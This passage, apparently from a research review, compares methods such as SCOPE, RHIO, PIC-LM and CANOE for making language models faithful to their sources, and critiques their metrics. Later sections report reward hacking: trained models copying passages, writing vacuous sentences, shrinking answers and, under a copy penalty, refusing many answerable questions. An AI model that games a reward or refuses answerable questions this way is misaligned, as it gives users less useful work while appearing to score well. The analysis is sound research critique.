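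A model could get a perfect score by printing the list of claims unchanged. To check for this, He and colleagues had another model grade, from 1 to 5, how well each answer followed the user's instructions. Printing the list scored 2.01, Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.75 and PIC-LM scored 3.92.

Preference training raised precision on the partial tasks but lowered the share of answers with no unsupported claim, from 57.8% to 52.9%. A developer who tracked only claim-level precision would have missed the drop, which came entirely from XSum. He et al. noticed that PIC-LM had trouble keeping its summaries within the limit of 20 to 25 words, and a longer summary has more claims that can be unsupported.

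Some of the published figures for the partial tasks are inconsistent. PIC-LM's perfect-answer rate is listed as 49.3% on both tasks, but their average is given as 52.9%. Its precision on FACTS, the other partial task, is listed as 89.8%, but the confidence interval is 42% to 49%. The main pattern doesn't depend on these numbers, but the exact scores may need correcting.

### Do models hallucinate in over 70% of outputs?

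He and colleagues write in their abstract that leading models "still hallucinate against user-provided input in over 70% of generations". This figure comes from the "perfect" column for the full tasks, where no model exceeded 28%. But an answer can fall short of a perfect F1 score without containing any hallucination.

Suppose the input has 20 claims, and an answer includes 19 of them and adds nothing. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 95%, so its F1 score is about 97%. It counts towards the 70% even though everything in it is supported. Leaving out a claim breaks the rules of the full task, but it isn't a faithfulness hallucination.

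The share of perfect answers also depends heavily on the number of claims. GPT-4o's share was 7.7% on biographies with about 50 input claims and 47.3% on "Explain Like I'm Five" questions with about 13, although its F1 scores were similar, at 91.9 and 93.9.

Mistakes by GPT-4o mini, the grader, will have a similar effect. If a grader wrongly rejected 2% of supported claims, and its errors were independent, an answer with 50 claims, all supported, would pass only 36% of the time.

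The partial tasks give a better idea of how often models add something, because omissions don't count against the model. GPT-4o had at least one claim marked unsupported in about 32% of those answers, which is less than half the headline figure but still high for a task that gives the model a list of facts.

### Do manufactured errors resemble real ones?

Training on artificial unfaithful examples is useful only if the model also learns to avoid its natural errors. To see whether the two kinds of error are similar, Huang and colleagues sorted 50 of Llama-2-7B's ordinary unfaithful answers by type of error and compared them with answers the model gave with its retrieval heads disabled. In both groups, the most common answers started from the source and filled in the rest with invented material, followed by answers that were wholly invented. This similarity is reassuring, but the comparison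 is coarse because it used only 50 ordinary answers and three broad categories.

They also compared ways of making the bad answers. Having a language model swap names or relations in a good answer barely improved faithfulness. Asking the model outright for an unfaithful answer worked better, and disabling retrieval heads worked best. Such swaps work well for short answers but are much less useful here, perhaps because they teach the model to avoid wrong names, which are only one of the ways a paragraph can go wrong. Bad answers from a copy of the model with its retrieval heads disabled also worked better than those from a model of another size, which fits the idea that a model learns most from errors like its own.

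In the SCOPE paper, Duong and colleagues show how different noise levels change one sentence based on a table. The table lists Daniel Henry Chamberlain as the 76th governor of South Carolina, who took office on December 1, 1874. At a noise level of 0.1, the bad answer adds that he was the first governor elected by popular vote, which could easily pass for a real hallucination. At 0.4, it calls him the first woman elected governor in the United States. At 0.5, it says he took office in 1974, and at 0.8, it is about a Japanese astronomer.

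Training worked best at noise levels of 0.4 to 0.6, where the errors in this example are absurd. A model can apparently learn something useful from errors it would never make. It may learn something general, such as putting less weight on words that would be likely without the source, whatever the particular mistakes. If so, realistic errors matter less for a method like SCOPE than the right distance between the two answers.

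PIC-LM's bad answers are realistic in a different sense, because a competent model wrote them and they are bad only in that they don't match the input they are paired with. But they teach the model about omissions and additions, not about misreading. Deleting a claim would never produce an error like the false ultrasound advice, which wrongly combined facts from the source. RHIO's bad answers may include such errors, but the average scores for all three methods combine every type of error, so they don't show whether this type became rarer.

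### When the good answer is unfaithful too

SCOPE treats every reference answer as the better one, but in XSum more than three quarters of the reference summaries contain something that the article doesn't support. Training can still help if, for example, the reference has one unsupported detail and the mixed answer has four, because the model learns to prefer the answer with fewer. But training on that pair doesn't discourage the unsupported detail in the reference.

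An XSum example that Duong and colleagues present as a success illustrates this. The article reports that Middlesbrough are signing a 21-year-old Ajax forward, whom it calls only Fischer. The ordinary model's summary named the player as Nicklas Bendtner, a different Danish footballer. SCOPE's summary named him as "Nicky Fischer" and said he had joined for "an undisclosed fee". The surname is right, but the article text in their paper doesn't include a first name or mention a fee. These are the kinds of detail that a journalist's opening sentence would supply. AlignScore gave the summary 83 out of 100.

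Another of their experiments suggests how much training on the references harms faithfulness. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, instead of on XSum. Its XSum summaries got an AlignScore of 84.7, compared with 56.3 for the model fine-tuned on the journalists' summaries and 65.1 for SCOPE. The general model's summaries were much less like the journalists', so the three scores aren't all for the same kind of text. Still, SCOPE seems to recover only part of the faithfulness lost by fine-tuning on XSum. On ToTTo, where the references follow the tables more closely, the general model scored lowest, at 35.9, compared with 46.4 for the specialized model and 51.9 for SCOPE.

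RHIO's good answers come from Llama-3.1-70B, which scored only 75.9 on GroundBench. If it did about as well on the training questions, MiniCheck would have rejected roughly a quarter of the sentences that RHIO's models learned to imitate. Llama-2-7B scored 73.0 after fine-tuning on those answers alone, slightly below Llama-3.1-70B, and 82.4 with the bad answers and contrastive decoding added. Because the smaller model outscored the one it imitated, this result is the best evidence in the three papers that models learn more from contrasting good and bad answers than from imitating good ones alone.

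He et al. dealt with the problem most directly. For full tasks, they start with the good answer and extract a list of claims from it to use as the input, so the input supports the answer almost by construction. An automatic check then removes any example where the two don't match perfectly (or, for biographies, almost perfectly). Without this filter, the supervised model's precision on partial tasks fell from 87.6% to 83.3%. However, a list extracted from a finished answer is much neater than the sources most users will have.

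### Does the training carry over?

SCOPE needs a set of reference answers for each task, and Duong and colleagues train a separate model for each dataset. When they applied SCOPE to the general model, its scores rose by only 1.9 points on both ToTTo and XSum, compared with 5.5 and 8.9 points for the specialized models. Its average on a set of general ability tests hardly changed. They conclude that the method works best in specialized settings. This is a reason to expect less from SCOPE as a baseline for general-purpose training, which is how Si and colleagues use it in their CANOE experiments.

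RHIO's training questions all came from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches that also supplies some or all of the questions in two of GroundBench's five sets. The 7B model also improved on sets from other sources, by 9.3 points on the Reddit questions and by 7.4 points on questions written by experts in 32 fields. The skill therefore transfers between kinds of question. All five sets are question answering, so GroundBench doesn't test whether the skill would transfer to summaries or reports.

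PIC-LM's precision was 97.5% on 286 questions from BioASQ, a biomedical question set outside its training data, compared with 80.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. The share of answers with no unsupported claim rose from 22.4% to 57.0%. He et al. first broke the biomedical texts into claims, so the format matched the model's training data even though the subject was new.

Ordinary documents seem to be harder. He and colleagues also tested PIC-LM on ambiguous questions with passages from Wikipedia, scoring each response by the share of known correct answers it contained. When they gave the models lists of claims, PIC-LM scored 61.5% and Llama 3.1 8B 52.5%. When they gave them the original passages, some of the other models improved a good deal and PIC-LM's lead became small. The test doesn't measure whether a model adds unsupported answers, but the results suggest that part of PIC-LM's advantage depends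 on getting its input as a list.

The three groups also trained only small, older models. None has more than 13 billion parameters, and the newest dates from 2024. A stronger model makes fewer and subtler mistakes, so training it on crude errors like SCOPE's may help less. RHIO and PIC-LM don't have quite the same problem, because their bad answers come from the model itself and should become subtler as it improves.

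## Can training on short answers make long answers faithful?

Unlike SCOPE, RHIO and PIC-LM, CANOE doesn't need long answers to train on. Its training questions all have short answers that a program can check, but the model has to write a long answer to each question before it gives the short one. Si and colleagues released CANOE in 2025 and published it in March 2026 at AAAI, an AI conference.

After this training, the share of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's long answers that contained no unsupported statements rose by 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the task. Simpler training on the same questions didn't help. One version lowered the scores, and after another, the model answered a request for a summary with "Comedy clubs".

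### Ten thousand questions from Wikidata

The data starts with 30,762 Wikidata facts about the subjects of heavily visited Wikipedia pages. Each fact is a triple, such as Super Mario, country of origin, Japan. For each triple, GPT-4o writes a passage of about 150 words that includes the fact, and a question whose answer is the last element, in this case Japan. Because the triple already contains the correct answer, nobody has to label the data.

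Si and colleagues made 10,000 questions in this way, with four kinds of context:

| Kind of context | What the model reads | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | A passage that states the answer | 2,000 |
| Reasoning-required | A longer passage with a chain of two to four facts to connect | 2,000 |
| Inconsistent | Passages from up to three questions, in random order | 1,000 |
| Counterfactual | Any of the above, with a false answer in place of the true one | 5,000 |

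"Inconsistent" is a slightly misleading name, because the combined passages come from different facts and needn't contradict one another. The model mainly has to find the relevant passage.

For the counterfactual half of CANOE's data, GPT-4o generates both the false answer and a passage meant to support it, but some of these passages may not support their labels. Bi and colleagues avoided asking a model to write falsehoods when they built ConFiQA.

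### Two answers and three rewards

The training method, *Dual-GRPO*, is a version of GRPO in which each output has three parts. The model writes out its reasoning, then a long answer in complete sentences, then a short answer of a few words. The reward is a sum:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{proxy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

Each reward term is 0 or 1. The accuracy reward is 1 if the short answer exactly matches the correct one, and the format reward is 1 if the output has the three parts with the right labels. The *proxy reward*, which is new, scores the long answer without a checker or a reference text.

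In the Super Mario example, the passage gives his origin as Japan, the long answer is "Super Mario originated from Japan.", and the short answer, "Japan", earns the accuracy reward. To score the long answer, the program replaces the passage with the long answer and gives the model the same question again. If the model outputs "Japan", the long answer earns the proxy reward. If the long answer had been "Super Mario originated from Italy.", the model would probably have output "Italy", and the proxy reward would have been 0.

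Si and colleagues argue that a long answer which passes this test must be faithful to the context, easy to understand and relevant to the question. The claim about relevance is fairly convincing, because if the long answer doesn't mention the country of origin, the model can only answer from memory.

But memory is a problem here. Most models know where Super Mario comes from, so a long answer that doesn't mention a country could still get a second reply of "Japan". The false passages largely prevent this. The table shows what should happen if the altered passage says South Korea, and if the model falls back on memory whenever the text in front of it doesn't give a country. (The South Korean version and the vague answer are invented.)

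| Passage says | Long answer | Second reply | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | "Super Mario originated from Japan." | Japan | 1 |
| Japan | "Super Mario is a famous video game character." | Japan | 1 |
| South Korea | "Super Mario originated from South Korea." | South Korea | 1 |
| South Korea | "Super Mario originated from Japan." | Japan | 0 |
| South Korea | "Super Mario is a famous video game character." | Japan | 0 |

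When Si and colleagues replaced the 5,000 counterfactual examples with factual ones, the average faithfulness score on long tasks fell from 74.6 to 69.7. The untrained model scored 66.6, so more than half of the gain from training depended on the counterfactual examples. That fits the memory explanation, but the accuracy reward also discourages answering from memory when a passage is false. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

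Replacing the 1,000 inconsistent examples lowered the score almost as much, to 70.2. It would be surprising if each of those examples helped as much as several counterfactual ones. The scores are averages over two rounds of testing, not over several training runs, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

Dual-GRPO scores the long and short answers separately, but it adds the rewards together and applies one advantage to every token in the output. Suppose a group has seven outputs. Four earn all three rewards, one loses only the accuracy reward, one loses only the proxy reward, and one loses both. The totals are 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the two outputs that scored 2 each get an advantage of about −0.59. Training therefore makes a good long answer followed by a wrong short one less likely, just as it does a bad long answer followed by a right short one. Over thousands of questions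 the model can still learn which habits earn rewards, but the signal about long answers is noisier than the separate rewards suggest.

### What happened with plain GRPO

Si and colleagues also tried running ordinary GRPO on the same questions, rewarding only correct short answers. The resulting model was nearly useless for long answers. It replied "Ballet" when asked for the type and definition of a dance described in a passage, and "Comedy clubs" when asked to summarize an article about a struggling comedy club. CANOE summarized the same article in several sentences about how the new owners had turned the club around.

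| Version of Llama 3 8B | Short tasks: accuracy | Long tasks: faithfulness | Long tasks: quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.9 | 66.6 | 64.3 |
| Plain GRPO on short answers | 66.6 | no valid score | 23.5 |
| CANOE | 73.1 | 74.6 | 79.7 |

Accuracy here is a looser measure than exact match. GPT-4o assigns the quality score by rating how readable and coherent a response is. Si and colleagues left the faithfulness score blank because it is meaningless for fragments such as "Ballet", which contain no statements to check.

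They describe the plain GRPO model as copying spans of text from the context, but their third example doesn't quite fit. When asked to simplify a passage about the release of *Pokémon Red and Green*, the model replied "Pocket Monsters Red and Green". The passage doesn't contain the words "Pocket Monsters", which come from the games' Japanese title, so the model seems to have added them from memory even in a five-word reply.

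The collapse is real, but it may be weaker evidence about the effects of short-answer training than it appears. The prompt for plain GRPO asked for "a concise response that directly answers the question", while CANOE's prompt asked for both a long answer and a short one. Si and colleagues tested CANOE with its training prompt. If they did the same for plain GRPO, the model was told to be concise each time it was asked for a summary, after 10,000 training questions on which concise answers had earned reward.

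The comparison also changes two things at once, because CANOE adds both a separate place for the long answer and a reward for that answer. The missing experiment is to train a model to write both answers but reward it only for accuracy and format. That model might keep its ability to write paragraphs just because exact match applies to a different part of the output. Without that experiment, we can't tell how much of CANOE's success comes from the proxy reward, the most original part of the method.

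### Gains by type of task

Si and colleagues report that CANOE raised Llama 3 8B's overall score by 22.6 points and took it past GPT-4o. Both statements are correct, but neither is mainly about long answers. The table compares the models on each task, using accuracy by the looser measure for short tasks and the share of responses in which MiniCheck found no unsupported statement for long tasks.

| Task | Type | Llama 3 8B | CANOE | GPT-4o |
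|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | Short, altered facts | 58.2 | 80.9 | 42.7 |
| CNQ | Short, altered facts | 45.2 | 73.4 | 55.9 |
| FaithEval | Multiple choice, altered facts | 52.0 | 74.6 | 47.5 |
| FiQA | Short, true facts | 59.3 | 84.9 | 79.6 |
| FollowRAG | Short, ordinary retrieved passages | 44.8 | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| XSum | Long, summaries | 64.2 | 74.4 | 80.7 |
| WikiLarge | Long, simplified texts | 77.1 | 84.4 | 88.1 |
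| CLAPNQ | Long, answers to questions | 58.5 | 64.9 | 70.3 |

CANOE gained 23 to 28 points on the first four tasks and 6 to 10 on the long ones. GPT-4o was ahead on all three long tasks, averaging 79.7 against CANOE's 74.6. CANOE's higher overall score therefore comes from the short tasks, where it averaged 73.1 against GPT-4o's 56.7.

The size of the 22.6-point gain also depends on scoring by exact match. On FiQA, the untrained model scored 11.4 on exact match, although 59.3% of its responses contained the right answer. Much of the rise to 82.7 after training must therefore come from a change in the form of the answers. If a response only has to contain the right answer, the overall gain is 16.2 points.

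CANOE's gains may depend more on how closely a test resembles the training data than on answer length. FollowRAG also has short answers, but CANOE gained only 6.9 points on it and stayed behind GPT-4o. FollowRAG's passages come from real searches and may not contain the answer, which limits the possible gain. ConFiQA and FiQA are much closer to the training data, because Si and colleagues chose the training facts using Bi and colleagues' procedure for those two sets, with the same 41 relations and the same kind of popular subjects. The largest gains came mostly on questions like those in training, and gains were smaller on ordinary text, whether the answer was short or long.

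Some of the long-form gain may come from the prompt. CANOE's prompt has the model reason before it answers, while the untrained Llama model got a plain instruction to summarize, simplify or answer. The paper doesn't report results for the untrained model with CANOE's prompt, a control that would have taken little compute. Reasoning made little difference to summaries and simplified texts from DeepSeek and Claude models in the same paper, so the prompt probably isn't the whole explanation.

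Results in Chinese support the claim that the training carries over. CANOE's training passages were in English and a few hundred words long, but the 8B Llama model's score for summarizing Chinese meeting transcripts, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 42.2 to 65.2. The gain was much larger than on XSum, and the task is very different from answering a question about a Wikidata fact.

### How the other methods did on long tasks

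Si and colleagues also trained the same base models with three other methods. The first was supervised fine-tuning on CANOE's 10,000 short questions. The second, Context-DPO, uses pairs of answers to short questions, in which one answer is faithful to the given text and the other follows what the model already learned. For the third, SCOPE, they used 10,000 XSum articles. The table shows the change in the long-form faithfulness score from the untrained model, in points.

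| Method | Llama 8B: XSum | Llama 8B: WikiLarge | Llama 8B: CLAPNQ | Qwen 7B: XSum | Qwen 7B: WikiLarge | Qwen 7B: CLAPNQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on short answers | −2.0 | −2.9 | −3.2 | −8.2 | −6.5 | −4.0 |
| Context-DPO | +1.0 | +1.1 | +0.6 | −3.2 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| SCOPE | +6.1 | +3.2 | +1.3 | +4.9 | +14.2 | +2.0 |
| CANOE | +10.2 | +7.3 | +6.4 | +9.0 | +28.3 | +4.0 |

Fine-tuning on short answers lowered all six scores, although it raised Llama's accuracy on ConFiQA from 58.2 to 70.3. Context-DPO also helped on ConFiQA but did almost nothing for long answers. These results and the collapse under plain GRPO are good evidence that learning to follow a passage in short answers doesn't automatically make a model's long answers more faithful.

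SCOPE improved every long-form score, most consistently on the summaries it had trained on, but CANOE still scored higher on those summaries. SCOPE was at a disadvantage, though, because it was trained on XSum's often unfaithful references and started from a general-purpose model. RHIO would have been a fairer comparison, at least on CLAPNQ, but Si and colleagues discuss it without testing it.

Qwen2.5 7B's 28-point gain on WikiLarge is a poor guide to what CANOE adds. The model started at 57.8, far below the 14B model's 82.3, and even SCOPE's training on news summaries raised its score by 14 points. It probably had an unusual problem that almost any training on complete sentences would fix. CANOE raised the 14B model's score by 8.8 points, to 91.1. That was above GPT-4o's score, but the 14B model stayed behind GPT-4o on the other two long tasks.

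### One fact tested, the rest ignored

A long answer can earn the full proxy reward and still contain a hallucination. Suppose the passage says only that Super Mario is a video game character from Japan, and the model writes:

> Super Mario originated from Japan. His designer based him on a carpenter he had met on a train.

The second sentence is invented. When the program replaces the passage with these two sentences and asks for the country of origin, the model answers "Japan". The output scores 3 out of 3, the same as an output with only the first sentence. If both outputs are in the same group, they get the same advantage, so training doesn't favour the faithful one.

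An invented sentence lowers the proxy reward only if it interferes with the second reply. A claim that Super Mario grew up in Brooklyn might lead the model to answer "United States", and then the proxy reward would be 0. So training somewhat discourages additions that bear on the question, but not unrelated ones such as the carpenter.

Asking several questions about the passage instead of one would penalize more omissions and contradictions, but it would still miss additions, because no question about the passage would concern a carpenter it never mentions. To catch additions, the questions have to come from the answer, as they do in the older checker FEQA. Answering them reliably from the passage then requires a checker, which CANOE was designed to avoid.

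*Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper on training models to search for information, rewards reasoning separately for following from the retrieved text and for leading to the final answer. In CANOE, the long answer comes just before the short one, much as a chain of thought does. The proxy reward tests only whether the long answer leads to the right short answer, without comparing it directly with the passage. Like Nie and colleagues, *Beyond Correctness* found that rewarding only final answers often leaves the reasoning unfaithful, and CANOE's long answers could have the same weakness.

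One of CANOE's published successes shows how this might look. The question, from CLAPNQ, is what Greeks say when they break plates. The untrained Qwen model replied that the passages don't mention it. CANOE's version cited an episode of the sitcom *Three's Company* in which a character breaks plates and shouts "Opa!", and inferred that Greeks might say this. It added that "Opa!" often expresses "joy, excitement, or approval". Si and colleagues mark all three sentences as correct, but they don't print the passage, and the last sentence could easily have come from the model's background knowledge. A proxy reward for the answer "Opa!" would have been the same with or without that sentence, whatever its source.

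### Copying the passage

The model could also earn the proxy reward by copying the whole passage into the long answer. It would then answer the same question from the same text both times, and be right about as often the second time as the first. The copy would usually fit, since training passages average a few hundred words and the output limit is 1,024 tokens.

In early experiments, Si and colleagues added a reward based on the length of the long answer to discourage direct copying. They found no significant difference in performance on the tasks and left the reward out of the final method.

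This doesn't show that copying was rare. The faithfulness measure accepts copied sentences because the passage supports them, so a model that copied a lot could score about the same as one that copied a little. A better test would measure copying directly, as *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) does by calculating the share of an answer's words that fall inside long verbatim matches with the source. CANOE's paper reports no such figure.

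Other results in the paper don't settle the question either. At the end of training, the Llama model earned the accuracy reward 70.3% of the time and the proxy reward 66.1%. Both rewards rose gradually, which Si and colleagues take as a sign that the model wasn't hacking them, but they would also rise gradually if the model were slowly learning to copy.

They also found that CANOE's long answers contain the correct answer to short questions more often than its short answers do (92.3% against 80.9% on ConFiQA), and they recommend showing users the long ones. But every ConFiQA passage contains the answer, so copying the whole passage would score 100%.

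The printed examples are somewhat reassuring because CANOE's outputs in them mostly paraphrase, but one has a different fault. The *Pokémon* passage says that an enhanced blue version followed *Red and Green*, and that the blue version was "reprogrammed" as *Red and Blue* for other countries. CANOE's simplification says that *Red and Green* themselves "were later enhanced and reprogrammed for international release". The paper marks this as correct, and many readers would accept it, but it merges two versions of the game, just as the ultrasound advice merged two ranges of weeks.

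### What people thought of the answers

Si and colleagues also had three PhD students compare CANOE's 8B model with the untrained Llama model on 90 long-form examples, 30 per task. For each example, the students chose a winner or called a tie on readability, faithfulness, helpfulness and naturalness. The majority decided, and when there was none, the students discussed the example and voted again. The researchers conclude that CANOE reduces faithfulness hallucinations without making the writing worse.

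That agrees with MiniCheck's scores, but a sample of 30 per task is only large enough to detect big differences. For example, if the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 would still happen about 36% of the time. The students also compared CANOE only with the model it started from, so we can't tell from their votes whether CANOE beats SCOPE or approaches GPT-4o, or how many of its answers were fully faithful.

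Neither the students nor the automatic scores measured coverage directly. GPT-4o rated quality by clarity and organization, so a clear, well-organized summary that left out the main point could score well on both quality and faithfulness.

### Independent tests and follow-up work

Another group has tested CANOE, though only on short answers. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, compared several methods using Llama 3 8B. Their FaithEval score for CANOE, 71.4, is close to the 74.6 that its developers reported. Their score for Context-DPO is wildly different:

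| Who ran the test | CANOE | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 74.6 | 37.5 |
| Long and colleagues | 71.4 | 80.2 |

Long and colleagues left out 241 of the test's 1,000 questions because they had trained their own model on them. This omission can't explain the gap, because Context-DPO would have scored only about 49 even if all the questions it got right in the first test were among the remaining 759. Differences in prompts, training or the way a program extracts the chosen option seem more likely causes. CANOE's own result held up reasonably well, but its 37-point lead over Context-DPO became a 9-point deficit, which is a good reason not to rely on the baselines in a single paper. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published an independent test of CANOE's long-form scores.

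The developers reused the proxy idea in *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) to train a checker, an 8-billion-parameter model that judges whether a document supports a claim and explains its verdict. An explanation earns a reward if it helps a weaker model, such as an untrained Llama 3.1 8B, reach the correct verdict. The weaker model is also given the document and the claim, so it may have been right without the explanation, and a useless explanation can then earn the reward. But every training example has a known verdict for the whole claim, whereas CANOE has a known answer for only one fact in a paragraph. The checker outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 on average across 12 test sets.

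Separate evidence suggests that at least one habit can transfer from short answers to long ones. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained models to refuse short questions they couldn't answer. After this training, a small Qwen model also refused about 30% of a set of difficult biography requests instead of writing unsupported claims. These models answered from memory, so the result concerns factuality rather than faithfulness. Refusing is also a single decision about a whole request, so it may transfer more easily than leaving one invented sentence out of a paragraph.

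CANOE's training doesn't encourage the model to refuse. Its passages are meant to always contain the answer, so a reply saying that the answer isn't in the passage earns neither the accuracy reward nor, in most cases, the proxy reward. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) argues that faithfulness training has concentrated on correct responses to whatever context the model gets. It pairs each question with one context that contains enough information and another that doesn't, and rewards the model for abstaining on the second. A model trained only with CANOE hasn't practiced abstaining, so if it is asked to compare two breeds of cat and the passage describes only one, it might well fill in the other.

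Si and colleagues acknowledge that CANOE improves long answers only indirectly, and that directly synthesizing long-form training data "remains under-explored". PIC-LM's lists of claims are one possible starting point, because they specify everything an answer may contain, whereas a Wikidata triple specifies only the fact the question asks for.

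## Why does rewarding supported sentences teach models to copy?

Si and colleagues designed CANOE to train without a checker. The more direct approach is to have a checker judge every sentence of a long answer and reward the model for the share that the context supports. A model can raise that share by writing more carefully, but also by copying sentences from the context, which will nearly always support them.

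### Early signs in summarization

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, suspected that many methods for making summaries more faithful worked mainly by making models copy more. To test this, they set out to measure how faithful a model becomes through copying alone. They sorted pairs of news sentences and headlines from the Gigaword dataset into four groups by how many of the headline's words came from the source sentence. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of BART, a small language model, on each group, without doing anything to encourage faithfulness.

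The table compares these four models with a model trained in the ordinary way on all the data and with two methods meant to improve faithfulness. *Loss truncation* drops training examples that the model predicts very poorly. *DAE* trains only on the words that a checker marks as supported.

| Training | Words taken from the source | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Group with the least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
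| Second group | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third group | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Group with the most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| All the data | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| All the data, with loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% |
| All the data, with DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% |

Both methods beat ordinary training, but a model simply trained on headlines with more copying would have been about as faithful. Linear interpolation between the last two groups gives faithfulness of about 87.8% and 87.5% at the methods' levels of copying.

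Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from copying, but these figures don't fully support that. Going by the same line, the extra copying accounts for less than one of the three or four points gained. The ordinary model was unusually unfaithful for the amount it copied, and the two methods mostly corrected that. With only 200 headlines judged per model, a difference of a point or two means little.

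A headline can copy less and still be faithful, though. Ladhak and colleagues used human judgements to pick the faithful headline with the least copying for each source. Of the headlines picked, 98% were faithful, and only 63.6% of their words came from the source. An automatic selector's picks were faithful much less often (84.2%), but they were still slightly more faithful than headlines from ordinary training and copied less (64.6%).

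In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) started with a model already trained on XSum's one-sentence summaries and rewarded it when an entailment model judged that the article implied its summary. Human raters found 27.3% of its summaries fully supported before this training and 56.6% after.

The model hardly copied more, but its summaries shrank from about 22 words to 18. For a more cautious version of the model, Roit and colleagues inspected 60 summaries whose verdict had changed during training, and 27 of them had dropped details. One had reported arrests "on suspicion of manslaughter" and later reported only the arrests. Raters still thought the new summaries were better at conveying the important points. But the smallest model they trained ended up with summaries half as long as the journalists'.

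A model may have little opportunity to copy when it writes a one-sentence summary, because few sentences in a news article summarize the rest. It can more easily assemble an answer of several sentences by copying them from the source text.

### The arithmetic of copying

*Copying Is Not Grounding*, published in October 2026, examines this problem in question answering. It counts a sentence as copied if at least half its words are in runs of five or more words that appear verbatim in the given passages. It calls all other sentences *authored*.

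Suppose an answer has $n$ sentences, of which $n_c$ are copied and $n_a$ are self-written. The checker supports a share $s_c$ of the copied sentences and a share $s_a$ of the self-written ones. The reward is the share of all sentences that it supports:

$$R = \frac{n_c s_c + n_a s_a}{n}$$

Let $\rho$ be the share of sentences that are copied, $n_c/n$. The self-written share is then $1-\rho$, so

$$R = \rho s_c + (1-\rho)s_a = s_a + \rho(s_c - s_a)$$

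If the checker marks 95% of copied sentences and 80% of self-written ones as supported, a model that copies 30% of its sentences gets an average reward of 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.845. If it copies 80% of them, the reward rises to 0.92, although it writes no better than before. To reach 0.92 while still copying only 30%, it would have to raise the share of its own sentences marked as supported from 80% to about 91%.

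Copying raises the reward only if $s_c$ is larger than $s_a$, which the equation alone doesn't establish. It was larger for all four models and all four sets of questions that the researchers sampled. One set, ASQA, consists of ambiguous questions whose answers need to cover several readings. When Qwen3.5-9B, a small Alibaba model, answered these questions, the checker rejected 15.3% of the model's self-written sentences and 4.2% of its copied ones.

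Much of this gap is real. In RAGTruth, where people marked the errors, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote in their own words contained an error, compared with 1.9% of the copied sentences. Part of the gap could still be bias, because Godbole and Jia found that checkers favour wording that matches the source.

Copying scores well even before training starts. Researchers sampled eight answers to each question and picked the one with the highest reward. In every model and every set of questions, the chosen answers copied more than the average answer did.

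### Training on the share of supported sentences

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways. They prompted the model to answer "in your own words", so copying also violated an instruction. The table's "vacuous" column gives the share of the model's supported self-written sentences that the checker would accept from the question alone, such as "The song was released." in reply to a question about a song. The last column gives the share of ASQA's known short answers that appear in the response, a rough measure of coverage.

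| Training | Reward | Length in words | Words copied | Refusals | Vacuous | Known answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 74 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% | 45.5% |
| Plain GRPO | 98.9 | 14 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% | 27.6% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 56 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 60 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 92.0 | 37 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% | 20.2% |

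Plain GRPO almost maximized the reward. The share of copied words rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, responses shrank from 74 words to 14, and 81% of them had no sentence the model wrote itself. The responses also contained far fewer of the known answers, so this is a clear case of reward hacking.

Under plain GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B copied very little and instead learned to write generic sentences. Its most frequent were "A film was made." and "A song was released." It scored 99.8 on the reward but included only 0.5% of the known answers. Copying is evidently one of several easy ways to get a high score from the checker, and which one a model learns first depends on the model.

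DPO also increased copying when the researchers built preference pairs by ranking the model's own answers on the same reward. Copying still rose, though by less, to 44.9% of words when the two answers in every pair copied almost equally. Among sentences the model wrote itself, the checker was more likely to accept those with wording closer to the passages, so preferring supported sentences may teach a model to phrase things more like the source even when neither answer copies more than the other.

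### What the two penalties did

A *KL penalty* is a common defence against reward hacking. It penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. GRPO usually includes this penalty, though the plain version used here leaves it out. Adding the penalty kept copying at about its original level, but refusals more than doubled, answers got shorter, and more of the supported sentences were vacuous.

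The researchers tried only one strength of this penalty. They argue that a stronger one would reduce both the shortcuts and the gain in reward, because training would still favor whatever scores well. Roit and colleagues' results fit this argument. When they kept their model closer to its starting point, its summaries stayed longer, at about 20 words, but raters found only 39.0% of them fully supported, compared with 56.6% when the model could move further away.

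The other defence was to subtract a penalty for copying:

$$R - \lambda c$$

Here $c$ is the share of the answer's words that are copied, and $\lambda$ is the gap between $s_c$ and $s_a$ in the model's own answers before training, about 0.07 for Qwen3.5-9B. This is meant to exactly cancel the advantage of copying. Copying fell to 11.8% of words, but the model now refused 64.5% of the questions.

A refusal contains no copied text and no claims about the subject. Since the average reward was still 92, the checker must have accepted most refusals as supported. Many weren't justified. Across all the models and question sets, when a model trained with the copy penalty refused, a judge model rated the passages as answering the question at least partly 47.2% of the time.

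### One score for the whole answer

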